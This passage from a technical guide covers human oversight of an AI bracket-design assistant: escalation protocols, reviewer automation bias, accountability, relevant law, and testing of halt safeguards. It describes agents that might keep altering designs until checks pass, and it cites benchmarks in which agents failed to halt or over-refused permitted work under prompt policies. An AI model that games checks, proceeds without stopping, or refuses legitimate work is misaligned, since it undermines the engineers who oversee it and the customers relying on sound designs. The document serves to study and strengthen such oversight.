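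| Options | Ask the customer, assign a fatigue analysis to a specialist, or decline the job |
| Blocked actions | Issuing a drawing, sending a quote and ordering material |
| Reviewer | A named engineer with authority over fatigue work, a deputy and a deadline |
| Versions | Language model, extraction code, approved range and materials table |
| Before resuming | Validate a fatigue method for this case, then run the full set of design checks |

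The missing-information row is probably the most useful. It prevents the engineer from treating 97 MPa as the answer and provides a list of questions for the customer. The table leaves out the model's confidence because the request would need a halt at any confidence level.

If the run halts after the system has produced a design, the package should also include the drawing, the solver files and the results of every check. An engineer who gets only a written summary can't find an error that the summary omits. The full files should be linked, because searching 80 pages of logs for the trigger would tire reviewers.

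### How CHAP records an escalation

In CHAP, people, agents and software services share a workspace. Before a message can change anything there, a central service called the Coordinator checks whether the message has the right form, whether the sender is authorized to send it, and whether it complies with the workspace's policy.

If the bracket assistant abstains, the Coordinator logs the abstention with its category and escalates to a person or group. The reviewer can approve, reject or change a proposal, abstain as well, or escalate it further. Each log entry can include the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry leaves a detectable break in the chain. Undoing a step adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place.

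When a reviewer changes an artefact, CHAP stores the exact difference and the reason. An optional field records whether the reviewer refined the agent's decision or replaced it. Making a bracket 12 mm deep instead of 10 mm would be a refinement, whereas switching from aluminium to steel would usually be a replacement. If engineers often replace the assistant's decisions on one kind of bracket, the company should probably remove that kind from the approved range.

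CHAP can also limit a reviewer's authority. In one example, a refund is too large for one person to approve, so several reviewers vote on it. A bracket company could use the same mechanism to require a second engineer for anything that hangs above people.

CHAP is still a draft. Shahid and colleagues published version 0.2 in June 2026. Two implementations pass the same set of tests, which shows that the software follows the protocol but not that reviewers catch more bad designs. Shahid and colleagues list comparative studies as future work. The protocol also can't detect when a person approves something without reading it.

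One of CHAP's sample policies would be a poor choice for engineering. It allows a system in normal operation to skip review, or review only a sample, when the task is not marked as highly critical and the model reports a confidence of at least 0.85. CHAP does not claim that this figure is accurate. A design company should write its own policy, in which leaving the approved range always causes a halt.

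### What Siemens documents about its checkpoints

Commercial design agents already advertise human review. On 16 March 2026, Siemens (2026) announced the Fuse EDA (electronic design automation) AI Agent, which plans and runs chip and circuit board design work across many tools, from concept to manufacturing sign-off. Siemens claims "native support" for human checkpoints, role-based access controls, and audit trails. It also claims that built-in validation and rules for chip and board design prevent errors.

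The vendor's announcement gives no test results to support these claims. It doesn't specify what triggers a checkpoint, what the reviewer sees or what happens if nobody responds. It presents the checkpoints mainly as a way to protect confidential designs rather than to catch wrong ones. Automation World's *Siemens Releases Domain-Scoped AI Agent for Electronics Manufacturing Workflows* (2026) repeats the claims without an independent test.

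Siemens also advertises "autonomous recovery loops" without explaining their limits. The agent might just make a few harmless retries after a tool crashes, or it might keep changing a design until a check passes. Before using the agent on real work, a customer could find out by planting a violation of a mandatory rule in a test design, leaving the checkpoint unanswered overnight, and seeing in the morning whether the agent has changed the design or sent it to the next tool.

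## Making the engineer's review effective and accountable

A working checkpoint ensures only that a halted design reaches an engineer. At the bracket company, that engineer has about 36 minutes for each halt, and 49 of the week's 67 halts are false. The halts prevent harm only if the engineer spots the faulty designs among them. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from programmers checking AI-written code, and some from medicine.

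### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers of automated plants automate everything they can, and leave the operators to monitor the machinery and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely run the plant by hand lose the skill to do so, and they have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Monitoring is hard too, because even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

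Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't easily tell whether a particular decision is right, only whether it looks acceptable.

An engineer who checks the assistant's bracket designs is in a similar position. The assistant handles the routine designs, so the engineer gets less practice but receives the hardest cases. A more reliable assistant makes the engineer's training more important, because failures become too rare to learn from. Unlike a plant operator, who may have only seconds to act, the engineer can leave a halted design until the next day.

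### Two experiments with programmers

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

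Programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better. In the worst example, a function returned the elements common to two lists, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it would have rejected some correct results. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who missed one.

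Suppose 10% of designs are wrong and an engineer reviews them as accurately as these programmers. About 7% of the approved designs will still be wrong, and 83% of the rejected ones will have been fine. (In the bracket company's cost rule, a catch rate of 49% instead of 80% would raise the threshold for a halt from 1% to about 1.6%.)

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied code review with AI help. They planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 experienced developers. One fault made a hexadecimal converter use base 8 instead of 16. Some reviewers started without an existing review, and others started from one written by ChatGPT Plus, which then ran on GPT-4.

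Developers who started from a ChatGPT review and those who worked unaided both found a median of 50% of the planted faults, even though the ChatGPT reviews had already identified 42% on average. The aided developers kept most of ChatGPT's comments, concentrated on the lines it had flagged, and found few other planted faults. They also didn't save time, averaging 56 minutes per review compared with 42 for the unaided group, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

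Neither experiment shows that people are more lenient with AI than with each other. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) tested that directly by asking 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code change. They accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex, but labeling the change as the work of a human or an AI made no statistically supported difference. Plausible mistakes may be hard to find whether a human or an AI makes them.

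### Why a competent engineer approves a bad design

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice without checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool didn't flag. In the case of the bracket whose load file contained 300 N instead of 3,000 N, an engineer who accepts the assistant's summary of "300 N, 120 MPa" makes an error of commission. An engineer who looks only at a warning about a hole and never opens the load file makes an error of omission.

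False alarms push people towards ignoring the tool. When about three in four halts are false, an engineer soon learns that "approve" is usually the right answer. Warnings on routine work have a similar effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that people may stop noticing a label marking AI-generated code if nearly every change carries it.

Skill loss is harder to measure. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues distinguish skill with file formats and software, which an agent can take over, from the judgement needed to see whether a result makes physical sense. They worry more that companies will stop giving engineers time to develop that judgement. They also warn that constant supervision could be exhausting.

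A reviewer may also lack context. An engineer checking a bracket, for example, might not know that it will hang beside an oven. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, who described how hard it is to validate plausible code without reliable information about the project. Of these, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review when an AI had written the change, compared with 14.6% when a person had.

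Deadlines make these problems worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is high. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off to the side the AI's estimate was on. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers and overturned 38 right ones. Time pressure didn't change how often the AI's advice misled them, but it made the resulting errors larger.

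### How much of this applies to design review

The 49% catch rate came from programmers who received a $12 gift card and had no stake in the result, so it does not predict how engineers would perform. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, and all four studies without evidence of the bias involved such experts.

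Reviewers also describe themselves as cautious. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 43.9% of respondents said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept AI-written changes without an explanation, even when automated tests had passed. But these are self-reports, and the experiment with 385 participants found no such effect on decisions.

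*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a firm that had told its developers to double their output. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes went on to submit a bug fix within a week slightly more often than those who submitted other changes, but they also submitted new features more often, by nearly the same margin. There was no clear sign that worse code was getting through review, but the company's records don't settle the question because the data couldn't link a fix to the change that had caused the bug.

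The artefacts differ too. A programmer can run a short function in a second, while a bracket can't be physically tested until someone has made it. However, an engineer can check a simple bracket's peak stress with one formula, which is much easier than reading 2,000 lines of circuit code. A company that wants to know its own catch rate will have to measure it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

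The engineer reads the customer's message and writes down the load and a rough peak stress before the system shows the assistant's figures. For the 3 kN bracket, the formula gives 1,200 MPa, and an engineer who has just written that down is unlikely to accept the assistant's figure of 120 MPa.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which this kind of step reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. But three such interventions failed with 373 participants assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who had made an initial guess still moved towards the language model's answer, although less strongly when that answer was wrong. The tumour experts had also made their own estimates first. The remedy is therefore most promising where the engineer can calculate something definite, and it takes only a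 few minutes. Tufano and colleagues similarly recommend using an automated review only after the manual one.

**Specific questions instead of an approval button.** Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions. The easier assertions usually let them compare each condition with the function's description. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. This is indirect evidence for questions that force a comparison, such as:

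- What load does the customer's message give, and is it per bracket?
- What load is in the solver's input file?
- Which condition in the request would make this method invalid?

The engineer should type the values in, because a tick box can become another approval button.

Adding a written explanation is a poor substitute, since it brought no overall benefit in the main experiment. Programmers were 54.3% accurate when the explanation left out a condition, compared with 62.7% when they had no explanation, and the incomplete explanations made them more confident. The drop in accuracy relative to complete explanations was statistically significant. Five other studies, which *AI Watchdog* also reviews, found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

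**Seeded errors.** The company occasionally plants a design with a known fault among the halted designs, mainly to measure how often engineers catch such faults. If an engineer catches 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 56% to 94%. That is wide, but much better than assuming a rate of 80%. Planted faults may also keep reviewers alert, though neither of the programmer experiments tested this. Engineers should know that the company plants faults, and the release service must refuse planted designs even if someone approves them.

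**Rotation.** Three engineers could take turns, each reviewing for one week and designing brackets by hand for two. This follows from Bainbridge's points about attention and practice, but it lacks the first remedy's experimental support. A new reviewer may know less about a case that has been open for a week, so whoever starts a difficult case should finish it.

Suppose two engineers review each design, and each is as accurate as the programmers and makes independent errors. At least one of them would reject 74% of the faulty designs, but also 45% of the sound ones. The second engineer should decide before seeing the first one's verdict, or their errors won't be independent.

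A language model could do the second review more cheaply, but its approval shouldn't replace a person's. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark of hardware code with bugs confirmed by simulation, found that models rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct code. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that more reviewing agents can't eliminate the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. A model is still useful for listing possible faults after the engineer's own review.

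The bracket company could start with the written estimate and the specific questions, which add little time, and use seeded errors to test whether both help. It should reserve second reviewers for brackets whose failure could injure someone.

### Involving the engineer from the start

All these remedies assume that the engineer arrives after the assistant has finished or halted. Mohammed (2025), in *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, instead describes a system in which an engineer takes part throughout the design of a processor:

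1. The engineer supplies a blueprint or checks one that the agent has drafted. It lists the components, their connections, the width of the data and the instruction set (the commands the processor understands).
2. The agent writes each component and a test for it. If a check fails, it proposes a fix, and the engineer has to approve the fix before the agent tries again. After a set number of attempts, for example three, the engineer can take over.
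3. The agent joins the components and compares the whole processor with a reference model after every instruction.
4. The engineer handles the final synthesis and the tests on real hardware.

The project produced two simple processors, one of which ran on a programmable chip. The agent was good at individual components, but tests of the complete system always found critical faults. In some designs, for instance, two components encoded the same instruction differently. Early blueprints often contained contradictory values or didn't define the instruction set, so the agent had to guess.

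By correcting the blueprint, an engineer could prevent such a fault instead of having to trace it back through dozens of files in the finished processor. In the bracket example, the engineer would similarly confirm "3 kN per bracket" before the assistant draws anything. The processor example comes from a single-author case study with no comparison group and no count of the faults that engineers caught or missed, so it shows that early involvement can work but not that it works better than a careful final review.

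Approving every fix also means making many small decisions, which brings back the problem of too many alerts. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users preferred check-ins at key milestones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already start supervising agents during configuration and planning. For an unusual bracket, sensible milestones are the extracted requirements, the analysis method and the finished design.

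An engineer who is involved early and helps choose the method is less likely to question it at the end. So for dangerous parts, a second engineer who took no part in the design should do the final check.

### Who may approve what

Brian Neff, an engineer at the instrument maker Liquid Instruments, told EEWorld that AI should never have final authority over requirements, validation criteria, acceptance decisions or risk assessments. That is one vendor's opinion, but it is a good starting rule. The bracket company could divide the authority like this:

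| Decision | Who may approve it |
|---|---|
| A missing fact, such as the span | The customer |
| A design within the approved range that a detector has flagged | An engineer qualified in static analysis |
| A design that needs another method, such as fatigue analysis | An engineer qualified in that method |
| A design whose failure could injure someone | The responsible engineer and an independent second engineer |
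| A change to the approved range | The engineers who own the validation evidence, not the reviewer of the current case |

The last row prevents someone under pressure from clearing a halt by changing the limit. Any of these engineers should be able to stop a release, even if they can't authorise one.

The engineer needs to approve the assistant's actions as well as its designs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a coding agent's actions may have effects that never appear in its code. Similarly, reviewing a bracket drawing would not reveal that the assistant had emailed it to the wrong supplier.

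### What the law requires and what is only guidance

| Source | Status | Relevance to a design system |
|---|---|---|
| US state licensing laws | Binding | Cover work that needs a licensed engineer |
| Position of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) | Guidance | Interprets an engineer's duty of responsible charge |
| DO-330 | Accepted way to show compliance in aviation | Covers tools used to develop or verify aircraft software |
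| EASA's AI concept paper | Guidance | Covers machine learning in aviation |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Binding, but not yet applicable | Covers only high-risk systems |

**Responsible charge.** US states license engineers, and their laws generally allow an engineer to seal only work done under their responsible charge, which usually means the engineer's direct control and personal supervision. The NSPE holds that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, doesn't meet this standard. On that reading, an engineer who gets a finished drawing and 36 minutes to review it shouldn't seal it, however careful the review. Each state's law and licensing board decide what is binding there.

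Many states exempt manufacturers' in-house engineers from licensing when they work on their employer's products. So the bracket company may not need a sealed drawing for a shelf bracket, but it might need one for a bracket that is part of a building's structure.

DO-330 (2011), published by the US standards body RTCA, describes how to qualify a software tool. Under its companion standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. There are five levels of qualification. A tool that could insert an error into the most critical flight software needs the strictest, and one that could only fail to detect an error usually needs the lightest. Aviation authorities accept these standards as one way to comply with their rules, but the standards aren't law.

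DO-330 wouldn't directly govern an assistant that designs brackets, but its logic is useful. The company doesn't have to trust the tool if engineers fully verify every output, but if they only glance at the output, the company is relying on an unqualified tool. A hosted language model that its supplier can change at any time would be very hard to qualify at the strict levels, and a deterministic checker is a much better candidate.

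In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its AI concept paper, which covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues cite it as the basis for requiring engineers to review the agent's plan and sign off on its outputs, but they still expect resistance to such agents in certification work. EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Neither the concept paper nor the proposed specifications are binding.

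Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

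Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under certain EU product laws. It can also be high-risk if the Act lists its purpose as sensitive, such as recruitment or the safe operation of an electricity grid. Engineering design as such isn't on that list. An assistant that designs brackets produces a drawing and isn't a component of the bracket, so it would normally not be high-risk, even if the bracket holds a lamp above a hospital bed.

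That could change if the same model controlled a safety function inside a product, such as stopping a lift. A tool that designs implants from a patient's scans might also qualify, because the software could itself count as a medical device. The Act regulates AI in aircraft mainly through aviation law, and Article 14 doesn't apply directly.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products. A company should check the amended text before it classifies a borderline tool.

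### Blame without control

The main objection to named reviewers is that they can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this can happen to the nearest human in an automated system, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

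The bracket engineer fits this description well. Managers chose the assistant, set the threshold and decided that one person would handle 67 halts a week. If a bad bracket gets through, the record shows the engineer's name next to "approved". Logs and signatures make this worse, because they document the engineer's decision in much more detail than the managers'.

Removing the name wouldn't help, because halted cases would then belong to nobody. The better answer is to give the reviewer enough control to deserve the responsibility:

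- **Authority.** The engineer can refuse a design, demand a different method or stop the whole assistant. Nobody in sales can overrule this. Another qualified engineer can, but has to sign for it and give a reason.
- **Time.** The company sets a minimum review time for each kind of case. When the hours run out, designs wait or the company accepts fewer requests.
- **Information.** The engineer gets the full review package, including a list of any checks that didn't run, and can question the customer directly.

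The approval should also specify what the engineer checked. An engineer can reasonably sign for the reading of the load and the choice of method. The owner of the materials table should sign for its values, and a manager for the threshold and the staffing. Then, if a review fails because the engineer had only four minutes for it, the record will show who set that limit.

A company can test whether its engineers control the release of a design by looking at what happened the last few times one of them refused a design close to a deadline. If the design shipped anyway, the engineer didn't have that control, and the company should record the release as the manager's decision.

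## Testing the safeguard and keeping it valid

Before launch, the bracket company has to test the whole safeguard, from the customer's message to the engineer's decision, because parts that work on their own can still fail when combined. Published evidence covers only some of what this test needs. Studies of engineering simulation show how to choose test cases, studies of office and IT tasks offer the most useful scoring of halts, and one aerospace team has measured how reliably its agent repeats a job.

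### Building the test set

Engineers should write down the correct response to each case before the system runs it. Otherwise they may end up excusing whatever it does.

| Kind of case | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6061-T6, static 2 kN, 150 mm, 20 °C | Complete the design |
| Odd but valid | The beehive scale | Complete the design |
| Just inside a limit | 80 °C | Complete the design |
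| Just outside a limit | 81 °C | Halt |
| Unfamiliar combination | 4 kN at 250 mm | Run the full solver |
| Missing requirement | No temperature | Ask |
| Conflicting requirements | 180 mm in the message, 220 mm on the sketch | Ask |
| Missing unit | A load of "1,000" | Ask |
| Wrong unit | 3,000 pounds-force entered as 3,000 N | Halt, because the true load is 13.3 kN |
| Held-out family | Brackets with a stiffening plate, none of them used in development | Flag the shape and don't rely on the surrogate |

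Each test case that should halt the system needs a matching case that differs in one detail and should go through, like the brackets at 81 °C and 80 °C. If the company scores the pairs as Liu and colleagues did, counting a pair as right only when both decisions are right, an agent that halts at random half the time will get 25% of pairs right on average. No policy that ignores the content of the cases can be expected to do better.

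The company should also plant faults in the middle of a run, for example by changing 3,000 N to 300 N in the load file or crashing the solver. Liu and colleagues found that when a reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had already revealed the reason.

### Why random test cases flatter the system

Developers often test a surrogate on a random share of its data. Suppose the company has simulated brackets at every 5 mm of span and sets aside a random fifth of them for testing. A 180 mm test bracket will probably have neighbours at 175 and 185 mm in the training data, so the surrogate only has to interpolate between them. *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems* (2026) calls this the most common evaluation flaw in its field. It recommends reporting errors separately for points between known values, points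 beyond the extremes of each parameter, and new geometries or configurations.

*Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) reports that a surrogate that predicts spending had an R² of 0.955 on random test cases, where 1 is perfect. When the test withheld whole groups of cases, some of the scores were negative, which is worse than always guessing the average.

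The kind of data a test holds out matters as much as the amount. For *AeroZoo*, Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) simulated airflow around seven families of shapes in eight kinds of enclosure, such as open boxes and tunnels. Their best surrogate had a mean velocity error of 8.2% of the inlet speed on random test cases. Holding out a whole family of shapes (blobs or CAD parts) barely changed its error on the same test cases, but holding out enclosures or arrangements of inlets and outlets multiplied the error by 3.8 to 8.4. On unseen enclosures, the surrogate was less accurate than assuming uniform flow.

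*ChannelFlow-Tools* (2025) found the opposite for shapes. Every surrogate it tested had a higher error on a family of obstacles missing from its training data. A company can't know in advance which kind of novelty will increase the error, so it should hold out several kinds in turn. For brackets, the way the part is fixed corresponds to the enclosure. A test that held out only new shapes could miss a large error on brackets bolted at both ends.

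*KPI-Conditioned Generative Design of Automotive Hood Inner Panels* included examples of every panel family in the training, validation and test data for its car hood surrogate. The surrogate's 7.34% stress error therefore applies to new variants of known families, and the paper states that it didn't test unseen layouts.

If the designs don't fall into families, the company can rank them by distance from the centre of its data. *Physical-state supervision for design-only Gaussian process surrogates of implosion simulations* (2026) trains on the central 60% of designs, tests on the outer 20% and discards those in between so that the test designs don't have close neighbours in the training set. Testing at several distances is worthwhile because *HyperShape* (2026) reports that accuracy fell gradually as shapes moved away from the training geometry.

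A held-out family must stay out of everything the company builds, including the surrogate's data, the examples in the prompt, the detector's past cases and the threshold calibration. The company can't remove brackets from a commercial language model's training text, so this test covers only the components the company builds.

*CarBench* (2025) warns that 50 held-out shapes give only a coarse estimate of a surrogate's error, and that shapes derived from a single design can make the surrogate look more accurate than it is. The same caution applies to testing halts. If the system stops on all 20 cases that should stop it, the true missed-case rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 such cases without a miss.

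### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Missed-case rate | Missed cases as a share of all cases that should have stopped the system |
| False-halt rate | False halts as a share of all cases that the system would have handled correctly |
| Coverage | Requests completed without a halt as a share of all answerable requests |
| Unsafe releases after review | Unsafe designs that pass the release point, per 1,000 requests |
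| Time to resolution | Time from the halt to a recorded decision |

To find out whether a halt was false, the company can run the halted case to the end in a test environment without access to the release service.

Accuracy, the share of cases with the right decision, is a poor substitute for these measures. In the invented week of 1,000 requests, 20 should cause a halt. Assume that the system would handle the other 980 correctly:

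| System | Accuracy | Missed-case rate | False-halt rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never halts | 98.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always halts | 2.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The single detector | 94.9% | 10% | 5% | 95% |

The system with no safeguard has the highest accuracy, while the system that always halts misses no cases but never completes a bracket. The company therefore has to report missed cases and coverage together.

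Coverage and the false-halt rate add up to 100% here only because nothing crashes. Crashes and invalid outputs need their own count, as in the wiring test by Shoaib and colleagues.

The number of unsafe designs released depends on the reviewers as well as the detector, so a company that measures only its detector can overlook a larger improvement. Suppose ten of the 20 requests would lead to unsafe designs, the detector stops nine of them, and reviewers catch 80% of those. On average, 2.8 unsafe designs are released, of which the detector missed one and engineers approved 1.8. A perfect detector would reduce the total to 2.0, while raising the reviewers' catch rate to 90% instead would reduce it to 1.9.

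Time to resolution should include cases that are still open. The slowest tenth of cases matters more than the average because a forgotten halt can hold up a customer for weeks. Some halts never reach anyone. In 17.8% of the runs where Liu and colleagues' agents should have abstained, the agent withheld the action but didn't clearly refuse or ask for clarification.

### How *Designing for Doubt* scores the balance

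Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use three measures in *Designing for Doubt* (June 2026). The *safety rate* is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent blocks or pauses, and the *usability rate* is the share of authorised scenarios that it completes without needless friction. The *informed refusal rate* is the share of blocks that name the specific problem, such as a missing employee number. They made each authorised scenario by supplying what was missing from a hazardous one.

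Of the 144 scenarios, 120 are hazardous, so an agent that refused everything would have an accuracy of 83%, a safety rate of 100% and a usability rate of zero.

They tested each model with no abstention policy, with a policy in its prompt, and with checks in the software that runs its tools. The table gives the safety rate followed by the usability rate for four of the seven models.

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checks outside the model |
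|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Including the policy in the prompt made all seven models safer, but GPT-4o then completed only one of the 24 authorised scenarios, down from 19. Checks outside the model gave the highest safety rate for every model. They also identified the problem in every block, whereas Llama without a policy identified it in only about half of its blocks.

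This supports enforcing halts in software, but the comparison has flaws. The prompt used with the outside checks also included an instruction not to ask again once the user had confirmed an action, and that instruction alone could explain much of the recovery in usability. The scenarios also came from only 24 originals, each with five paraphrases, so the 24 authorised scenarios may represent four different situations.

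The safety rate also has problems. It counts as a block any warning that an action's result couldn't be verified, even though the tool may already have run. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9–12.5% of hazardous scenarios to agents that declined on their own without calling a tool, which would be harmless. A design company should instead check its release log to see whether the forbidden order or drawing went out.

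### What ten straight passes show

Because a language model's output varies, each test case needs repeated runs. The agent that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tested on the turbine loads passed all ten runs.

If the agent passes with probability *p* and the runs are independent, it passes *k* times in a row with probability *pᵏ*. The lower limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which such a streak would have only a 5% chance:

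*p* = 0.05^(1/*k*)

| Straight passes | Lowest pass probability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

Ten passes therefore support a pass probability of at least 74% on that one scenario, so the agent could still fail about one run in four. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues took the 90% and 99% levels from aerospace materials qualification, but they recommend only three runs during development and at least ten before deployment, with more for critical or autonomous work. They accept ten because an engineer still reviews every output, so ten is too few for a bracket assistant that releases designs without review.

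The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of passing and doesn't affect the others. A script left over from the first run could help the second one pass. If the model's settings make it return identical text each time, ten runs contain no more information than one. The company should start each run in a clean folder, with the model settings it will use in service.

Even 299 passes on one scenario are no evidence that the assistant would pass another. If an assistant always handles metric requests correctly and always fails on imperial ones, repeating a metric request would never reveal the fault. A better use of 300 runs is to test thirty different scenarios, drawn at random from real requests, ten times each. If every run passes, the company can be 95% confident that the assistant would pass all ten runs on at least 90% of such requests.

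The scoring can also be too lenient. In the turbine-load test, code compared the final loads with a reference that an expert had checked, and Claude Opus 4.6, the model that ran the agent, judged the script. An expert agreed with the model's verdict on all ten runs, but every run was correct, so the test did not show whether the model would notice a bad script. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists leniency among the known faults of such judges and lets a mechanical check overrule a model's approval, but does not let a model's approval overrule a mechanical check.

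### Introducing the system in stages

The following sequence is a judgement about good practice, since no study has tested one for design halts.

The assistant should first run alongside the engineers without any authority. It receives real requests, but engineers design every bracket as usual and don't see its answer until they have finished. A second engineer settles any disagreement, because the first may be wrong. If 20 requests a week warrant a halt, three weeks provide about 60 such cases. That is enough to support a missed-case rate below 5% if the assistant misses none. The single detector would miss about six of them, and the company would discover this before customers did.

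This stage doesn't test the reviewers, because nobody depends on the halts yet. The company can test them in rehearsals with planted faults, including one that triggers a halt while the assigned reviewer is on holiday.

The assistant then goes into limited use, perhaps for shelf brackets in 6061-T6 carrying up to 1 kN. Engineers check every design at first, then only the halted ones. The company should decide beforehand which events would return the assistant to the previous stage, such as one confirmed unsafe release.

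### Checking designs that did not halt

When the safeguard misses a case, there is no halt to review, so engineers also have to sample the designs that passed without halting. In the invented week, 933 designs passed this way, and two of them should have halted. Checking ten at random takes six hours at 36 minutes each, and the sample has only about a 2% chance of including either of the two.

After 13 weeks, 130 checks without a problem would show that fewer than 2.3% of these designs should have halted. The true share is 0.2%, so random sampling can reveal a serious failure of the safeguard but not a small share of missed halts. Engineers should therefore also check designs whose warning scores fell just below the threshold and the first designs for each new customer. Only the random sample should count towards the estimated rate, because the targeted designs are more likely to contain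 problems.

The halt records also help with monitoring. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want each record to include the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the recovery step and its outcome, so that a company can count halts by cause. If the weekly total falls from 67 to 20, the customers may have changed or a detector may have stopped working.

### Retesting after a change

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues rerun their evaluation after any change to the model, prompt, tools or design documents. The bracket company could use these rules:

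| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Language model, prompt or extraction code | The full test set, with repeated runs |
| Solver or mesh program | Every case that uses it, including the extremes of load and span |
| Surrogate | The held-out families and the threshold calibration |
| Design standard or materials table | An engineer's review of every limit that cites it, then the full test set |
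| Threshold | The missed-case and false-halt rates on cases not used to choose it |

The old version stays in service until the new one passes. If a changed standard has made the old version invalid, the affected requests go to an engineer.

Liu and colleagues found in two model families that a better model can be worse at stopping. The company should therefore compare results case by case, because the average can rise even when the new model misses a case that the old one caught. Lecomte and Germain list drift in the language model's abilities among the remaining risks of their railway system. If a supplier can update a hosted model without notice, the company can run a small fixed set of cases every morning and halt all automatic releases if any result changes.

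Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expect a working test set to grow to hundreds of scenarios. Running 300 scenarios ten times each takes 3,000 runs for every change of model, so code has to do most of the scoring. The company should permanently add each confirmed missed case to the set. It should also keep some cases hidden from the people who adjust the prompts and thresholds, and replace those cases once these people have seen the results.

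### Widening the approved range

Suppose many halts are for static brackets at 80 to 90 °C, and engineers have approved the last 59. Those approvals are not enough to justify raising the limit to 90 °C, because an approval means only that an engineer found no fault. If 7% of approved designs are wrong, as in the earlier estimate based on programmers, about four of the 59 are wrong.

The approvals may not concern the assistant's work. If the assistant halted before designing anything and an engineer designed the bracket by hand, the approval is evidence about the engineer's method.

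A safer rule has five steps:

1. Propose one small change, such as raising the limit from 80 to 90 °C.
2. Have the assistant design the halted cases in that band without authority, while engineers continue to design the brackets that customers receive.
3. Count a design as correct only if a validated simulation, an independent calculation or a physical test confirms it.
4. Include every case in the band, even those that engineers rejected or customers cancelled.
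5. Give the evidence to the engineers who own the approved range, who decide whether to change it.

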